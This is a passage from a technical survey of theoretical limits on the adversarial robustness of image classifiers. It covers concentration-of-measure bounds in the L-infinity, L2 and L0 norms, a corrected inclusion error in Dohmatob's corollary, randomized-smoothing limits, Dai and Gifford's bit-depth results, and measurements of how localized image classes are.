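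The guarantee disappears once the data are slightly less spread out than uniform noise. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the safe part can fill up to 46.9% of the cube. The guaranteed share of failures for a class with peak density U is therefore 1 − 0.469U, which is 6.3% at U = 2 and reaches zero at U = 2.13. The single-coordinate classifier has exactly this 6.3% failure rate if the "light" images are spread evenly over the half of the cube it labels "light", because 6.3% of them have a deciding coordinate within 8/255 of the threshold.

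Shafahi and colleagues point out that the bound improves for a class that occupies little of the cube. With 1,000 labels, as in ImageNet, at least one label covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. Expanding the complement of that label's region by 8/255 reduces the safe volume from 0.1% to 0.077% of the cube. If the class fills its region evenly, so that U = 1,000, at least 23% of its images fail. This improves on 6.3%, but the guarantee vanishes when U reaches about 1,300, so it again leaves little room for clustering.

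With an L2 budget of κ√n, the L2 bound grows stronger as images get larger, but the L-infinity bound with budget κ does not depend on n. On CIFAR-10 with κ = 8/255, the L2 budget is 1.74 and the theorem covers all but about seven in a million uniform inputs, while the L-infinity bound covers 53%. An L2 budget of 1.74 lets an attacker move three coordinates all the way from 0 to 1, which defeats the single-coordinate classifier. The L-infinity budget prevents such large changes by limiting each coordinate to a change of at most 8/255.

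### Gaussian inputs

Prescott and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Gaussian inputs. It covers every Lp norm with p of 2 or more, where the Lp norm is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute changes, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. For standard Gaussian noise, a set with probability a has an ε-expansion with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is the L2 formula unchanged. The proof uses the same inclusion as on the cube: a perturbation's Lp norm never exceeds its L2 norm when p is at least 2, so the Lp expansion contains the L2 expansion.

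A half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to one coordinate axis shows that the formula can't be improved. The nearest point of this half-space differs from the input in only that coordinate, and a change to one coordinate has the same size in every Lp norm. The half-space therefore expands equally in all of these norms, and in the L2 norm it expands as little as possible.

They checked the result on 30,000 samples of standard Gaussian noise in 784 dimensions, with an L-infinity budget of 1. According to the theorem, the smallest possible expansion of a set with probability one half is 84.13%, and their search over half-spaces found one that expands to 84.18%. For a starting set with probability 5%, the theoretical minimum is 25.95% and the search found 26.37%. An older search method that builds regions from boxes found no expansion below 90% for the 5% set. For the set with probability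 one half, every region it found expanded to cover all the samples, so a poor choice of shape can make data look far more concentrated than they are.

For Gaussian inputs with a covariance matrix Σ, the theorem divides ε by the p-norm of Σ^(1/2), the matrix square root of Σ. For L-infinity, this norm is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row. The resulting bound is correct but can be very loose when pixels are correlated. In the earlier example, where each pixel has variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the row sum is about √(n/2). At n = 3,072 that is 39, which gives a 99% radius of 91.

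A short argument gives the best possible constant for L-infinity. Write the input as its mean plus Σ^(1/2)z, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and move z by an L2 distance t. Pixel i then changes by at most t times the Euclidean length of row i of Σ^(1/2), and that length is the standard deviation of pixel i. If s is the largest standard deviation of any pixel, an L2 expansion of t in z produces an L-infinity change of at most ts in the image. The expansion of a set with probability a therefore has probability at least

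Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε/s).

A threshold on the pixel with the largest standard deviation attains this exactly. In the example, s is 1, so the 99% radius is 2.33 rather than 91. The result does not depend on the number of pixels or the correlations between them.

Correlation also narrows the gap between the two classifiers. When pixels are independent, their variations mostly cancel in the average, so a tiny shift to every pixel can fool the brightness classifier. With a correlation of 0.5, much of the variation is common to all pixels and does not cancel, so the standard deviation of the average stays near 0.71 however large the image is. The brightness classifier then has a 99% L-infinity radius of about 1.64, not much below the 2.33 for a single pixel. A 1/√n law for the L-infinity norm therefore requires that the classifier combine many coordinates and that the data vary little along the combination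 it uses.

### The sphere

On the unit sphere, the L-infinity radius falls as 1/√n for every classifier. The L2 result also holds for L-infinity because the L-infinity distance between two points is never greater than their L2 distance. Shafahi and colleagues observe that their L-infinity guarantees are much stronger on the sphere than on the cube.

Most of this difference comes from the units. Coordinates on the unit sphere shrink as n grows, so a budget of 2.33/√n is 2.33 standard deviations of a coordinate. On the cube, a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the single-coordinate classifier's radius of 0.49 is 1.7 standard deviations. Relative to the spread of the data, an attacker has to make a larger change on the sphere than on the cube. The hardest half-sphere to attack is again the one whose boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis. If the boundary is instead perpendicular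 to a direction with equal weights on all coordinates, the 99% radius in the L-infinity norm is only about 2.33/n.

### Dohmatob's L-infinity corollary

Dohmatob claims the 1/√n law for data in ordinary flat space as well. The noise-level theorem described earlier gives an L2 threshold of σ · √(2 ln(1/q)) for a classifier with error rate q on a class. Corollary 1 divides this by √n, so the L-infinity threshold becomes

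σ · √(2 ln(1/q) / n).

By the corollary, at most a fraction q of the class stays correctly classified under attack at twice this budget. According to a remark in the appendix, the proof does not depend on the shape of the error set, so the claim covers every classifier that makes some errors.

The single-coordinate case contradicts the corollary. Suppose the class is standard Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, so σ = 1, and the classifier errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which gives an error rate of 1%. The corollary's threshold is then 0.055, and it implies that at most 1% of inputs are safe at a budget of 0.11. But an attacker with that budget can reach the error set only from inputs whose first coordinate is above 2.22. These are 1.3% of the class, so 98.7% remain safe.

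Dohmatob's appendix reverses an inclusion. It begins with the correct inequality that a vector's L2 norm is at most √n times its L-infinity norm. Every point within L-infinity distance ε of the error set is therefore within L2 distance ε√n of it, so the L-infinity expansion lies inside the L2 expansion. Dohmatob concludes the opposite, that the L2 expansion lies inside the L-infinity one, and then applies the L2 theorem to a set that may be much smaller than the theorem requires.

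The L-infinity norm is at most the L2 norm, and this inequality, which has no √n factor, does give a lower bound on the L-infinity expansion. The resulting L-infinity threshold is σ · √(2 ln(1/q)), the same as for L2. With σ = 1 and an error rate of 1%, the threshold is 3.03 instead of 0.055.

The corollary also covers other norms, and its conclusion is correct for those from L1 to L2 but fails for every norm above L2. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes and is at most √n times the L2 norm, so an L2 expansion of ε/√n lies inside the L1 expansion of ε. In that case the inclusion in the appendix is right and the printed inequality is backwards.

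For L-infinity, the factor is √n when the error set is a half-space whose weights all have the same size. It is still √n up to a constant when the weights are spread over a fixed fraction of the coordinates, and it is 0.80√n for random weights. If the classifier uses only k coordinates with equal weights, the factor is √k. For a curved error set to give a factor of order √n, the attacker must be able to reach it from most inputs by making small changes to many coordinates at once.

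Dohmatob's opening example, taken from Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors, includes both kinds of classifier. One feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 70% and its opposite otherwise. Each remaining feature is Gaussian noise with variance 1 and a small mean shift η towards the label. With 1,000 noisy features and η = 0.096, a classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time, but changing each noisy feature by 0.19 reduces its accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 70% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 affects its output.

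Tsipras and co-authors prove a limit for this example that is consistent with both results. Any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 7δ/3 once the budget reaches 2η. At 99% accuracy, robust accuracy is therefore at most 2.3%. At 70% accuracy, the limit is also 70%, which the single-feature classifier attains exactly. The theorem applies to the trade-off in one data distribution, and it allows a robust classifier that ignores the fragile features.

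Dohmatob also tested the corollary on trained networks. On simulated data in which every feature is equally informative, a network's accuracy collapsed once the L-infinity budget passed the predicted threshold, and a network trained on MNIST showed a similar curve. These results are compatible with the error in the proof, because a network trained on equally informative features will tend to combine many of them, and dividing by √n is roughly right in that case. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce such classifiers, but they don't rule out other kinds.

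### Certificates from random noise

A factor of √n also appears in randomized smoothing, a method for certifying robustness. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs a base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation s and the two most common labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no perturbation shorter than s · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))/2 in the L2 norm changes the answer. With s = 0.5, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the certified L2 radius is 1.16. Dividing by √n gives a certified L-infinity radius of 5.4/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.76/255 for ImageNet.

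Other kinds of noise can't avoid this decline. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove that the largest certifiable L-infinity radius falls at least as fast as 1/√n for any continuous, symmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. For the probabilities and standard deviation above, their formula limits the certificate to 16/255 at CIFAR-10 size and 2.3/255 at ImageNet size. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow the noise in different coordinates to be dependent. They find that certifying a fixed L-infinity radius for every base classifier requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to n in at least 99% of the coordinates. That much noise would hide the content of a large enough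 image.

These results limit smoothing, but a robust classifier may still exist for the same data. A smoothing certificate must hold for every base classifier with the observed probabilities, so the least robust one determines its size. In the proof by Kumar and colleagues, that classifier thresholds the sum of all coordinates, as the brightness classifier does. A concentration bound instead depends on the classifier that is hardest to attack. If the base classifier reads only one coordinate, its smoothed version is as robust in L-infinity as in L2, and at n = 3,072 the standard certificate understates its L-infinity radius by a factor of 55.

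More information about the base classifier can improve the certificate. The impossibility result in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) is limited to methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a later method that also measures this probability under a second, truncated noise distribution. That method can certify an L2 radius that grows as √n, and dividing that radius by √n gives an L-infinity radius that does not shrink with image size.

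## Calculating how many pixels a sparse L0 attack needs

A sparse attacker may change up to k coordinates of its choice in an input, each by any amount. If the inputs are uniform noise in an n-dimensional cube, about 2.1√n changes are enough to bring 99% of them into any set that fills half the cube. That is 59 of the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image, 117 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 817 of 150,528 for ImageNet.

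The order of difficulty in L0 is the reverse of that in L-infinity. A sparse attacker can always defeat the single-coordinate classifier, the hardest to attack in L-infinity, by changing one coordinate. The brightness classifier is easy to attack in L-infinity, but turning 99% of inputs "dark" with a sparse attack takes about 0.67√n changes, or 37 for CIFAR-10, even if the attacker sets the brightest coordinates to 0.

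### Why the L2 argument fails at p = 0

The L2 proof moves a point by a short Gaussian step, which usually changes every coordinate slightly. The L0 norm counts each of these changes as one, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.93 can have an L0 norm of n.

The argument weakens gradually as p falls. For p below 2, Shafahi and colleagues convert an L2 radius to the Lp norm by multiplying it by n^(1/p − 1/2), the largest possible ratio of the Lp norm to the L2 norm. The pth power of the Lp norm is the sum of |change|^p over all coordinates, which approaches the number of changed coordinates as p approaches 0. For 99% coverage on CIFAR-10, the converted bound allows a sum of 51 at p = 1, about 400 at p = 0.5, about 2,040 at p = 0.1 and 3,072 in the limit. At p = 0 the attacker must be allowed to change the whole image, so the bound is uninformative.

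### Counting the changes directly

Shafahi and colleagues use a different inequality for L0. Let A be any set in the cube, with volume vol(A). Changing at most k coordinates reaches A from all but a share

exp(−k²/n) / vol(A)

of the cube. If A fills half the cube, the uncovered share is at most 2 · exp(−k²/n), which falls to 1% at k = 2.30√n. For a class of images with peak density U, the limit on the share of safe inputs is again U times larger.

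Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proves the inequality by induction on the number of coordinates. Let f(x) be the number of coordinates an attacker must change to move x into A. The aim is to show that, for every t > 0, the average of exp(t · f) over the cube is at most exp(t²n/4) / vol(A).

1. Single out the last coordinate and call its value ω. The slice at ω contains every setting of the other n − 1 coordinates that gives a point of A when combined with ω. The shadow of A contains every setting that gives a point of A for at least one value of the last coordinate, so it is at least as large as any slice.
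2. An attacker can reach A in two ways. One is to keep ω and bring the other coordinates into the slice. The other is to spend one change on the last coordinate and bring the others into the shadow.
3. Assume the result for n − 1 coordinates and apply it to both routes. For a given ω, the average of exp(t · f) is at most exp(t²(n − 1)/4) times the smaller of 1/vol(slice) and exp(t)/vol(shadow).
4. Average over ω. Talagrand shows that this introduces a further factor of at most exp(t²/4) and replaces the volumes of the slice and shadow with vol(A). In the worst case, half of the slices are as large as the shadow and the rest are smaller by a factor of exp(t).

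The last step uses Markov's inequality. Wherever f is at least k, exp(t · f) is at least exp(tk), so the share of such points is at most the average of exp(t · f) divided by exp(tk). This gives the bound exp(t²n/4 − tk) / vol(A), which is smallest at t = 2k/n, where it equals exp(−k²/n) / vol(A).

The proof requires only that the coordinates be independent, regardless of the size of a change or the range of pixel values. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore state the inequality for any product distribution, in which each coordinate may follow its own distribution. The inequality can fail without independence. If one coin toss set every pixel to black or white, the data would consist of one black image and one white image, and a set containing only the black image would reach the white one only when k = n, with every pixel changed.

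Talagrand also allows coordinates to have different weights. If changing coordinate i has weight aᵢ, a total weight of u leaves at most exp(−u²/Σaᵢ²) / vol(A) uncovered. Suppose half of the coordinates show smooth sky and the other half show grass. Changes to the sky are easier to see, so they have weight 3, while changes to the grass have weight 1. At CIFAR-10 size, a total weight of about 285 is then enough for 99% coverage. That allows 285 changes to the grass or 95 to the sky, and which of these the attacker needs depends on the classifier.

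### A sharper form

The appendix of Shafahi and colleagues contains a stronger version, also due to Talagrand. The uncovered share is at most

exp(−(2/n) · (k − √(n · ln(1/vol(A)) / 2))²)

once k is larger than the square root inside the brackets. The proof is the same, except that it uses a power of 1/vol(A) and then chooses the best power. Talagrand points out that the result equals the best bound then known from martingales, an older method that reveals the coordinates one at a time.

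A shorter derivation, using McDiarmid's inequality, explains the two parts of the formula. The inequality applies to any function that changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes. Such a function is at least b below its average on at most exp(−2b²/n) of the cube, and the same bound holds for being at least b above it. The distance f is such a function, with average m. Since f is 0 on A, vol(A) is at most exp(−2m²/n), so m is at most √(n · ln(1/vol(A)) / 2). The points more than m + s from A then make up at most exp(−2s²/n) of the cube.

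For a half-cube, the average number of changes is therefore at most 0.59√n, and allowing another 1.52√n changes covers all but 1% of the cube. At CIFAR-10 size, the average is at most 33 changes, and 117 changes are enough to cover 99% of the cube.

The bound on the number of changes depends on the starting volume only through the square root of a logarithm. Shafahi and colleagues use this in their theorem that at least one vulnerable point exists. If a class fills 10^−100 of the cube at CIFAR-10 size, and the classifier gives its label to less than half of the cube, then at least one point in the class can be moved to another label with about 627 changes or fewer, which is a fifth of the image.

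### The best possible count

The constant 2.1 is still almost twice as large as necessary. Consider a classifier that labels an input "bright" if more than half of its coordinates exceed 0.5. In uniform noise, this count has a standard deviation of √n/2, and changing one coordinate alters it by at most one. Successfully attacking 99% of inputs therefore takes 2.33 · √n/2 ≈ 1.16√n changes. This classifier is harder to attack than the brightness classifier because moving a coordinate from 1 to 0 has no more effect than moving it from 0.51 to 0.49.

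No half-cube requires more than this when n is large. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) use a theorem by L. H. Harper to show that any set expands at least as much as some set defined in this way, by how many coordinates lie beyond a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives that number the largest standard deviation, so it requires changing the most pixels. Talagrand had already suspected that fair coin tosses were the worst case.

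Diochnos and colleagues obtain the same constant for black-and-white inputs, where every coordinate is 0 or 1. If the error region contains 1% of inputs, an attacker needs about 1.17√n flips to move half of all inputs into it and 2.34√n to move 99%. Direct calculations at n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agree with these limits. For a black-and-white image of MNIST size, 2.34√n is about 66 flips, whereas the sharper formula would give 85.

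The table shows the number of changes for 99% coverage from a half-cube.

| Image and unit | n | Simple formula | Sharper formula | Best possible for large n | Sharper count as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, coordinates | 784 | 65 | 59 | 33 | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10, coordinates | 3,072 | 128 | 117 | 65 | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, colour pixels | 1,024 | 74 | 68 | 38 | 6.6% |
| ImageNet, coordinates | 150,528 | 893 | 817 | 451 | 0.54% |
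| ImageNet, colour pixels | 50,176 | 516 | 472 | 261 | 0.94% |

In the pixel rows, the three colour channels of a pixel count as one unit. The inequality still holds because a coordinate can be any independent block of values, and Mahloujifar and colleagues count changes in blocks for the same reason. Counting pixels lowers the count by a factor of √3, but the attacker may change more values in total, since 68 pixels contain 204 values. Comparing a claim with the table therefore requires knowing whether the claim counts pixels or channel values.

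An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. An attack must change 7 times as many coordinates, but they make up a 7 times smaller fraction of the image. As with L2, the effect of image size therefore depends on how the budget scales. In the worst case, a budget of 50 coordinates reaches 96% of noise inputs at CIFAR-10 size and only 60% at ImageNet size, while a budget of 1% of all coordinates reaches 86% at CIFAR-10 size and almost 100% at ImageNet size. Some published attacks change a single pixel, far fewer than any count in the table.

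### Images with finitely many grey levels

Each value in a stored image has b bits, so it can take only 2^b levels, or 256 in an ordinary 8-bit image. Dai and Gifford count the finitely many possible images instead of measuring volumes. In their formulas, n is the side length of a square image and h is the number of channels, so n√h is the square root of the number of coordinates, n²h.

Their main theorem covers every class that contains at most half of all possible images, where a class is the set of images to which the classifier gives a particular label. For any c > 0, less than a share 2 · exp(−2c²) of the class can withstand every Lp perturbation of size

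(2 + c√n)^(1/max(p, 1)).

For L0 the exponent is 1, and setting the share to 1% gives c = 1.63. Moving more than 99% of the class to another label then takes at most 47 changes at MNIST size, 92 at CIFAR-10 size and 633 at ImageNet size. If each change can alter a whole colour pixel, the counts fall to 54 for CIFAR-10 and 366 for ImageNet.

These counts are lower than those from the sharper formula because Harper's theorem is stronger. The guarantee is also stronger, since it covers 99% of the class rather than 99% of the cube. This difference is large for small classes. If a class contains one image in a million, 99% coverage of the cube might miss it entirely. To reach 99% of that class, the sharper formula requires about 3.0√n changes, while Dai and Gifford's theorem requires only 1.63√n + 2, however few images have that label.

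Bounds in the other norms follow from the L0 bound. Each coordinate changes by at most 1, so changing k coordinates gives a perturbation with an L1 norm of at most k, an L2 norm of at most √k and an Lp norm of at most k^(1/p). As p grows, the perturbation size in the theorem approaches 1. The result is trivial in the L-infinity norm, because a perturbation of size 1 can turn any image into any other. The conversion can't give a smaller size because it lets each changed coordinate move across its full range, and even one such change has an L-infinity norm of 1.

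To show that the growth rate is right, Dai and Gifford analyse the brightness classifier, which adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with n/2. At least a fraction 1 − 4c of its "dark" class withstands every L0 or L1 perturbation of size c√n − 2. With c = 1/8, at least half of the class withstands any 4 changes at CIFAR-10 size and any 46 at ImageNet size. According to the main theorem, less than half of any class withstands 48 changes at the smaller size and 325 at the larger. The gap is wide, but both limits grow as √n. A theorem guaranteeing success with, say, log n changes would therefore have to use some specific property of the classifier.

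The next table gives both limits as numbers of coordinates. A class is r-robust at a given size if at least a fraction r of its images keep their label under every perturbation of that size.

| Norm | No class of at most half the images is r-robust at | The pixel-sum classifier's "dark" class is r-robust at |
|---|---|---|
| L0 and L1 | 2 + √(ln(2/r)/2) · √n | (1 − r)/4 · √n − 2 |
| L2 | the smaller of √(2 + √(ln(2/r)/2) · √n) and √(2 ln(2/r)) + 2√n/2^b | √((1 − r)/4 · √n − 2) / (2^b − 1) |

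These constants come from the 2021 paper. *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, Dai and Gifford's later conference version, states the same growth rates and the same condition that a class may take up at most half of the image space.

### How bit depth changes the L2 result

The number of grey levels affects the L2 limits but not the L0 limits, because L0 counts each change as one whatever its size. In a black-and-white image, every change has size 1, so the L2 norm is the square root of the number of changes and the required radius grows as n^(1/4). Finer levels let an attacker spread a perturbation thinly over many coordinates, which lowers its L2 norm.

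Dai and Gifford account for this with the second L2 expression in the table. Their proof starts from a stored image and moves to a random point in the small cell of the continuous cube around it. An L2 theorem for the cube then gives a nearby point with another label, which is rounded to a stored image. The random move and the rounding each add at most √n/2^b to the distance, so the total approaches a constant as the number of bits grows. The table shows the L2 size at which more than 99% of any class fails.

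| Bits per value | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The limiting value of 3.3 is much larger than necessary. The proof starts from the same cube inequality that gives the 0.93 radius, but drops a factor of √(2π). Keeping the factor would reduce 3.3 to 1.3. The direct formula for the cube gives 1.03 for 99% of a class that fills half the cube.

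For the brightness classifier, 8-bit storage starts to matter between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet size. On continuous noise, the classifier's 99% radius is 0.67 at every size. At CIFAR-10 size, an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly lowers each value by about three brightness steps, so rounding makes little difference. At ImageNet size, each value would have to fall by 0.44 of a step, which 8-bit storage does not allow. The best available attack instead lowers 44% of the values by one full step, and its L2 norm is 1.01. Above ImageNet size, the radius grows as n^(1/4), as it does for black-and-white images.

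The second expression in Dai and Gifford's table grows faster, as √n, when the number of bits is fixed. They leave open whether a better proof could reduce this to n^(1/4). Their lower limit for L2 is also loose, at only 0.013 for CIFAR-10 with 8 bits and r = 1%, because they assume that every changed value moves by a single step.

### Applying the bounds to human labels

Dai and Gifford argue that their theorems, which hold for every way of sorting images into classes, cover human judgement. They imagine a person at a monitor who gives each new image one label or leaves it unlabelled, while a computer stores the answers so that the same image always gets the same result. This procedure is a classifier that someone could build.

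They assume that the person would leave at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which is reasonable because most possible images look like static. The theorem then applies to the labelled images as a single class. At ImageNet size, more than 99% of them can be turned into an image that the person would not label by changing at most 633 values, or at most 366 pixels.

This result is less strange than it sounds, because the theorem gives every possible image equal weight. Most of the images that a person could just about label are closer to static with a barely recognisable object in it than to photographs, and a few hundred changes could plausibly remove the object. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes an apparent conflict between impossibility results of this kind and people's ability to classify most natural images under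 small perturbations. The two are compatible if photographs make up a tiny part of the labelled set, which would make the peak density of their distribution enormous.

Dai and Gifford connect their result to line drawings by overlaying a sketch of a parachute on a photograph and on random static. A viewer sees a parachute in both. The sketch is plainly visible even though it changes few pixels and is therefore small in the L0 and L1 norms. A budget of 366 pixels is enough to draw a thin circle about a hundred pixels across. The example with static goes beyond the theorem, which guarantees that a small change can move an image out of the labelled set, but not into it. If labelled images are rare enough, most static could be far from all of them.

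The explanation also doesn't carry over to the L2 norm, as Dai and Gifford acknowledge. Changing 366 colour pixels from black to white gives an L2 norm of 33, while their bound guarantees a perturbation of 6.3 or less for almost every labelled image. They leave open what those smaller perturbations look like to a person.

Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system meant to match human labels should not be robust to every small perturbation. If changing a few hundred pixels draws a parachute, a system whose output stays the same will not match the human label. They suggest training such systems on the small changes that people notice.

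## Replacing uniform noise with the density of real images

The radii calculated so far assume inputs spread evenly over the cube, but photographs of one kind of object cluster in a tiny part of it. The peak density U measures this clustering as the highest value of a class's probability density relative to uniform noise, so U is 1 for noise itself. For a typical class of seed photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, a 2026 measurement implies a U of at least 10^1067. At that density, the L2 bound guarantees nothing until the attacker can change a typical coordinate by half its range.

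### How peak density enters the bounds

In every norm, the share of safe inputs in a class is at most U times the safe volume. The table shows how large U can be before the guarantee disappears, for a CIFAR-10-sized image and a starting set that fills half the cube.

| Budget | Largest possible share of safe inputs | The bound binds only if U is below |
|---|---|---|
| L2, ε = 0.5 | U · (1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)) | 9.5 |
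| L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | U · (1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)) | 2.13 |
| L0, k = 50 coordinates | 2U · exp(−k²/n) | 1.13 |

In the L-infinity norm, even the largest possible budget, 1, gives no guarantee if the density bound U is 164 or higher.

A larger L2 or L0 budget does help, and if U stayed fixed as images grew, a constant MSE would eventually be enough. But U usually grows too. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.9. Its volume is 0.9^n, so U is (1/0.9)^n, which is about 10^36 at MNIST size, 10^141 at CIFAR-10 size and 10^6888 at ImageNet size. If we write U as exp(λn), then λ is 0.105 at every size. With an MSE of γ, the guaranteed share in the L2 norm becomes

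1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

As n grows, this approaches 100% if λ is below πγ, and the bound becomes vacuous if λ is above πγ. A typical change of eight brightness steps per coordinate makes πγ equal to 0.0031. The smaller cube would then need sides of at least 0.997, so the class would have to be almost indistinguishable from uniform noise. In the L0 norm, the attacker must be able to change more than a fraction of about √λ of the coordinates, which is 32% when the sides are 0.9.

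### Enlarging an image without adding detail

Shafahi and colleagues separate the effect of dimension from that of content by enlarging MNIST digits. They replace every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, so b = 2 raises n from 784 to 3,136. They prove that this multiplies the L2 limit by b. Every classifier for the enlarged digits can be fooled on at least a share p of a class with perturbations of size bε if and only if every classifier for the original digits can be fooled on at least the same share with perturbations of size ε.

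The proof converts a classifier for one image size into a classifier for the other. A classifier for enlarged digits also works on original digits if we enlarge them first. A perturbation with L2 norm ε that fools this combined classifier has L2 norm bε after enlargement. In the other direction, a classifier for original digits works on enlarged ones if we first average each block, and averaging shrinks the L2 norm of any perturbation by at least a factor of b.

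The norm of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the relative size of the perturbation and its MSE stay the same. On uniform noise, the L2 limit is constant and the MSE falls as 1/n. The same conversions show that enlargement leaves the L-infinity limit unchanged. For L0, a classifier can take each block's median instead of its average, because changing a single pixel alters the average. An attacker must then change at least half of a block's pixels to affect the median. The L0 limit therefore grows by a factor between b²/2 and b², compared with b for uniform noise.

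Shafahi and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that U grows exactly as fast as the exponential term shrinks. Strictly, though, the enlarged digits have zero volume in the larger cube, so U is infinite and the density bound is vacuous for any b above 1. The theorem does not need that bound because it follows from the two conversions.

Shafahi and colleagues also trained classifiers on digits 28, 56 and 112 pixels wide. Ordinary training produced classifiers that were much easier to fool at the larger sizes. With adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, the perturbation needed to fool the classifier roughly doubled each time the width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The researchers therefore attribute the ordinary classifiers' fragility at larger sizes to the training method.

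Shafahi and colleagues' comparison with CIFAR-10 changes the image content while holding dimension nearly constant. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 have 3,136 coordinates and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that U is smaller for more complex images. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so the class is tightly clustered and U is large, while photographs vary more and have a smaller U. A smaller U would lower the best robustness any classifier can achieve on photographs. The experiment is consistent with that explanation, but it compares particular trained networks, and they did not measure U for either dataset.

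### Localization and the existence of a robust classifier

A class is localized if almost all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) introduced this property as "concentration" in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* renamed it to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which describes how quickly sets expand under a class's own distribution. Localization instead compares the class with uniform noise and involves no distance.

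Pal and colleagues prove that localization is necessary for robustness. They scale inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1 and suppose that some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under L2 perturbations of size ε. At least one class must then have a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a region of volume at most

C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The safe points are those at least ε inside the assigned region, and the Brunn–Minkowski inequality shows that trimming a layer of thickness ε removes nearly all of the volume.

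The result is weaker than it looks, because Pal and colleagues also assume that no perturbation of size ε can take an input outside the unit ball. Every input therefore lies within a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has at most exp(−nε) of the unit ball's volume. This assumption alone makes every class localized, and the existence of a robust classifier only improves the constant C. The rates also depend on the choice of domain. The smallest ball containing the unit cube has about 2.07^n times the cube's volume, so even uniform noise on the cube has a rate of 0.73 relative to that ball.

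The L0 version in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* doesn't need this assumption. If a classifier withstands k changed coordinates with an error rate of at most δ, some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a volume of at most C · exp(−k²/n), where C is now at least 1. The paper infers that ImageNet is localized, since people can ignore changes to a few pixels. But for ten changed coordinates at ImageNet size, exp(−k²/n) is 0.9993, so a class could fill almost the whole cube and still satisfy the theorem. People would have to withstand more than 800 changes for the theorem to limit the volume to 1%.

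Localization is not sufficient for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore adds separation. Each class k needs a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets (here γ is a probability, not an MSE). Some classifier then has an error rate of at most δ + γ under perturbations of size ε. It assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, except where these enlarged sets overlap. The L0 paper extends the result to any distance. The proof relies on the separation between the sets and doesn't use their volume.

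One of their examples shows that the bound on the sphere does not cover every class. The first class surrounds a fixed point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates them perfectly. At a budget of 0.01, only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second are vulnerable, even in 1,000 dimensions. The density of the first class is unbounded at P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for it.

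### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three datasets. VegSeed has photographs of vegetable seeds, Food-30 has photographs of dishes, and ResynthDB has images from ten generators, with each generator as a class. They shrank the images to four sizes and put a box around each class.

1. Make at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, so each one yields 100 images.
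2. Find the principal components of the class, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.
3. Take the range of the images along each direction, and multiply the n ranges to get the volume of the smallest box aligned with those directions.
4. Calculate λ = −ln(volume)/n.

At λ = 0.80, the sides of the box have a geometric mean of exp(−0.80), or 0.45 of the pixel range. If the box contains the whole class, U is at least exp(λn).

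| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

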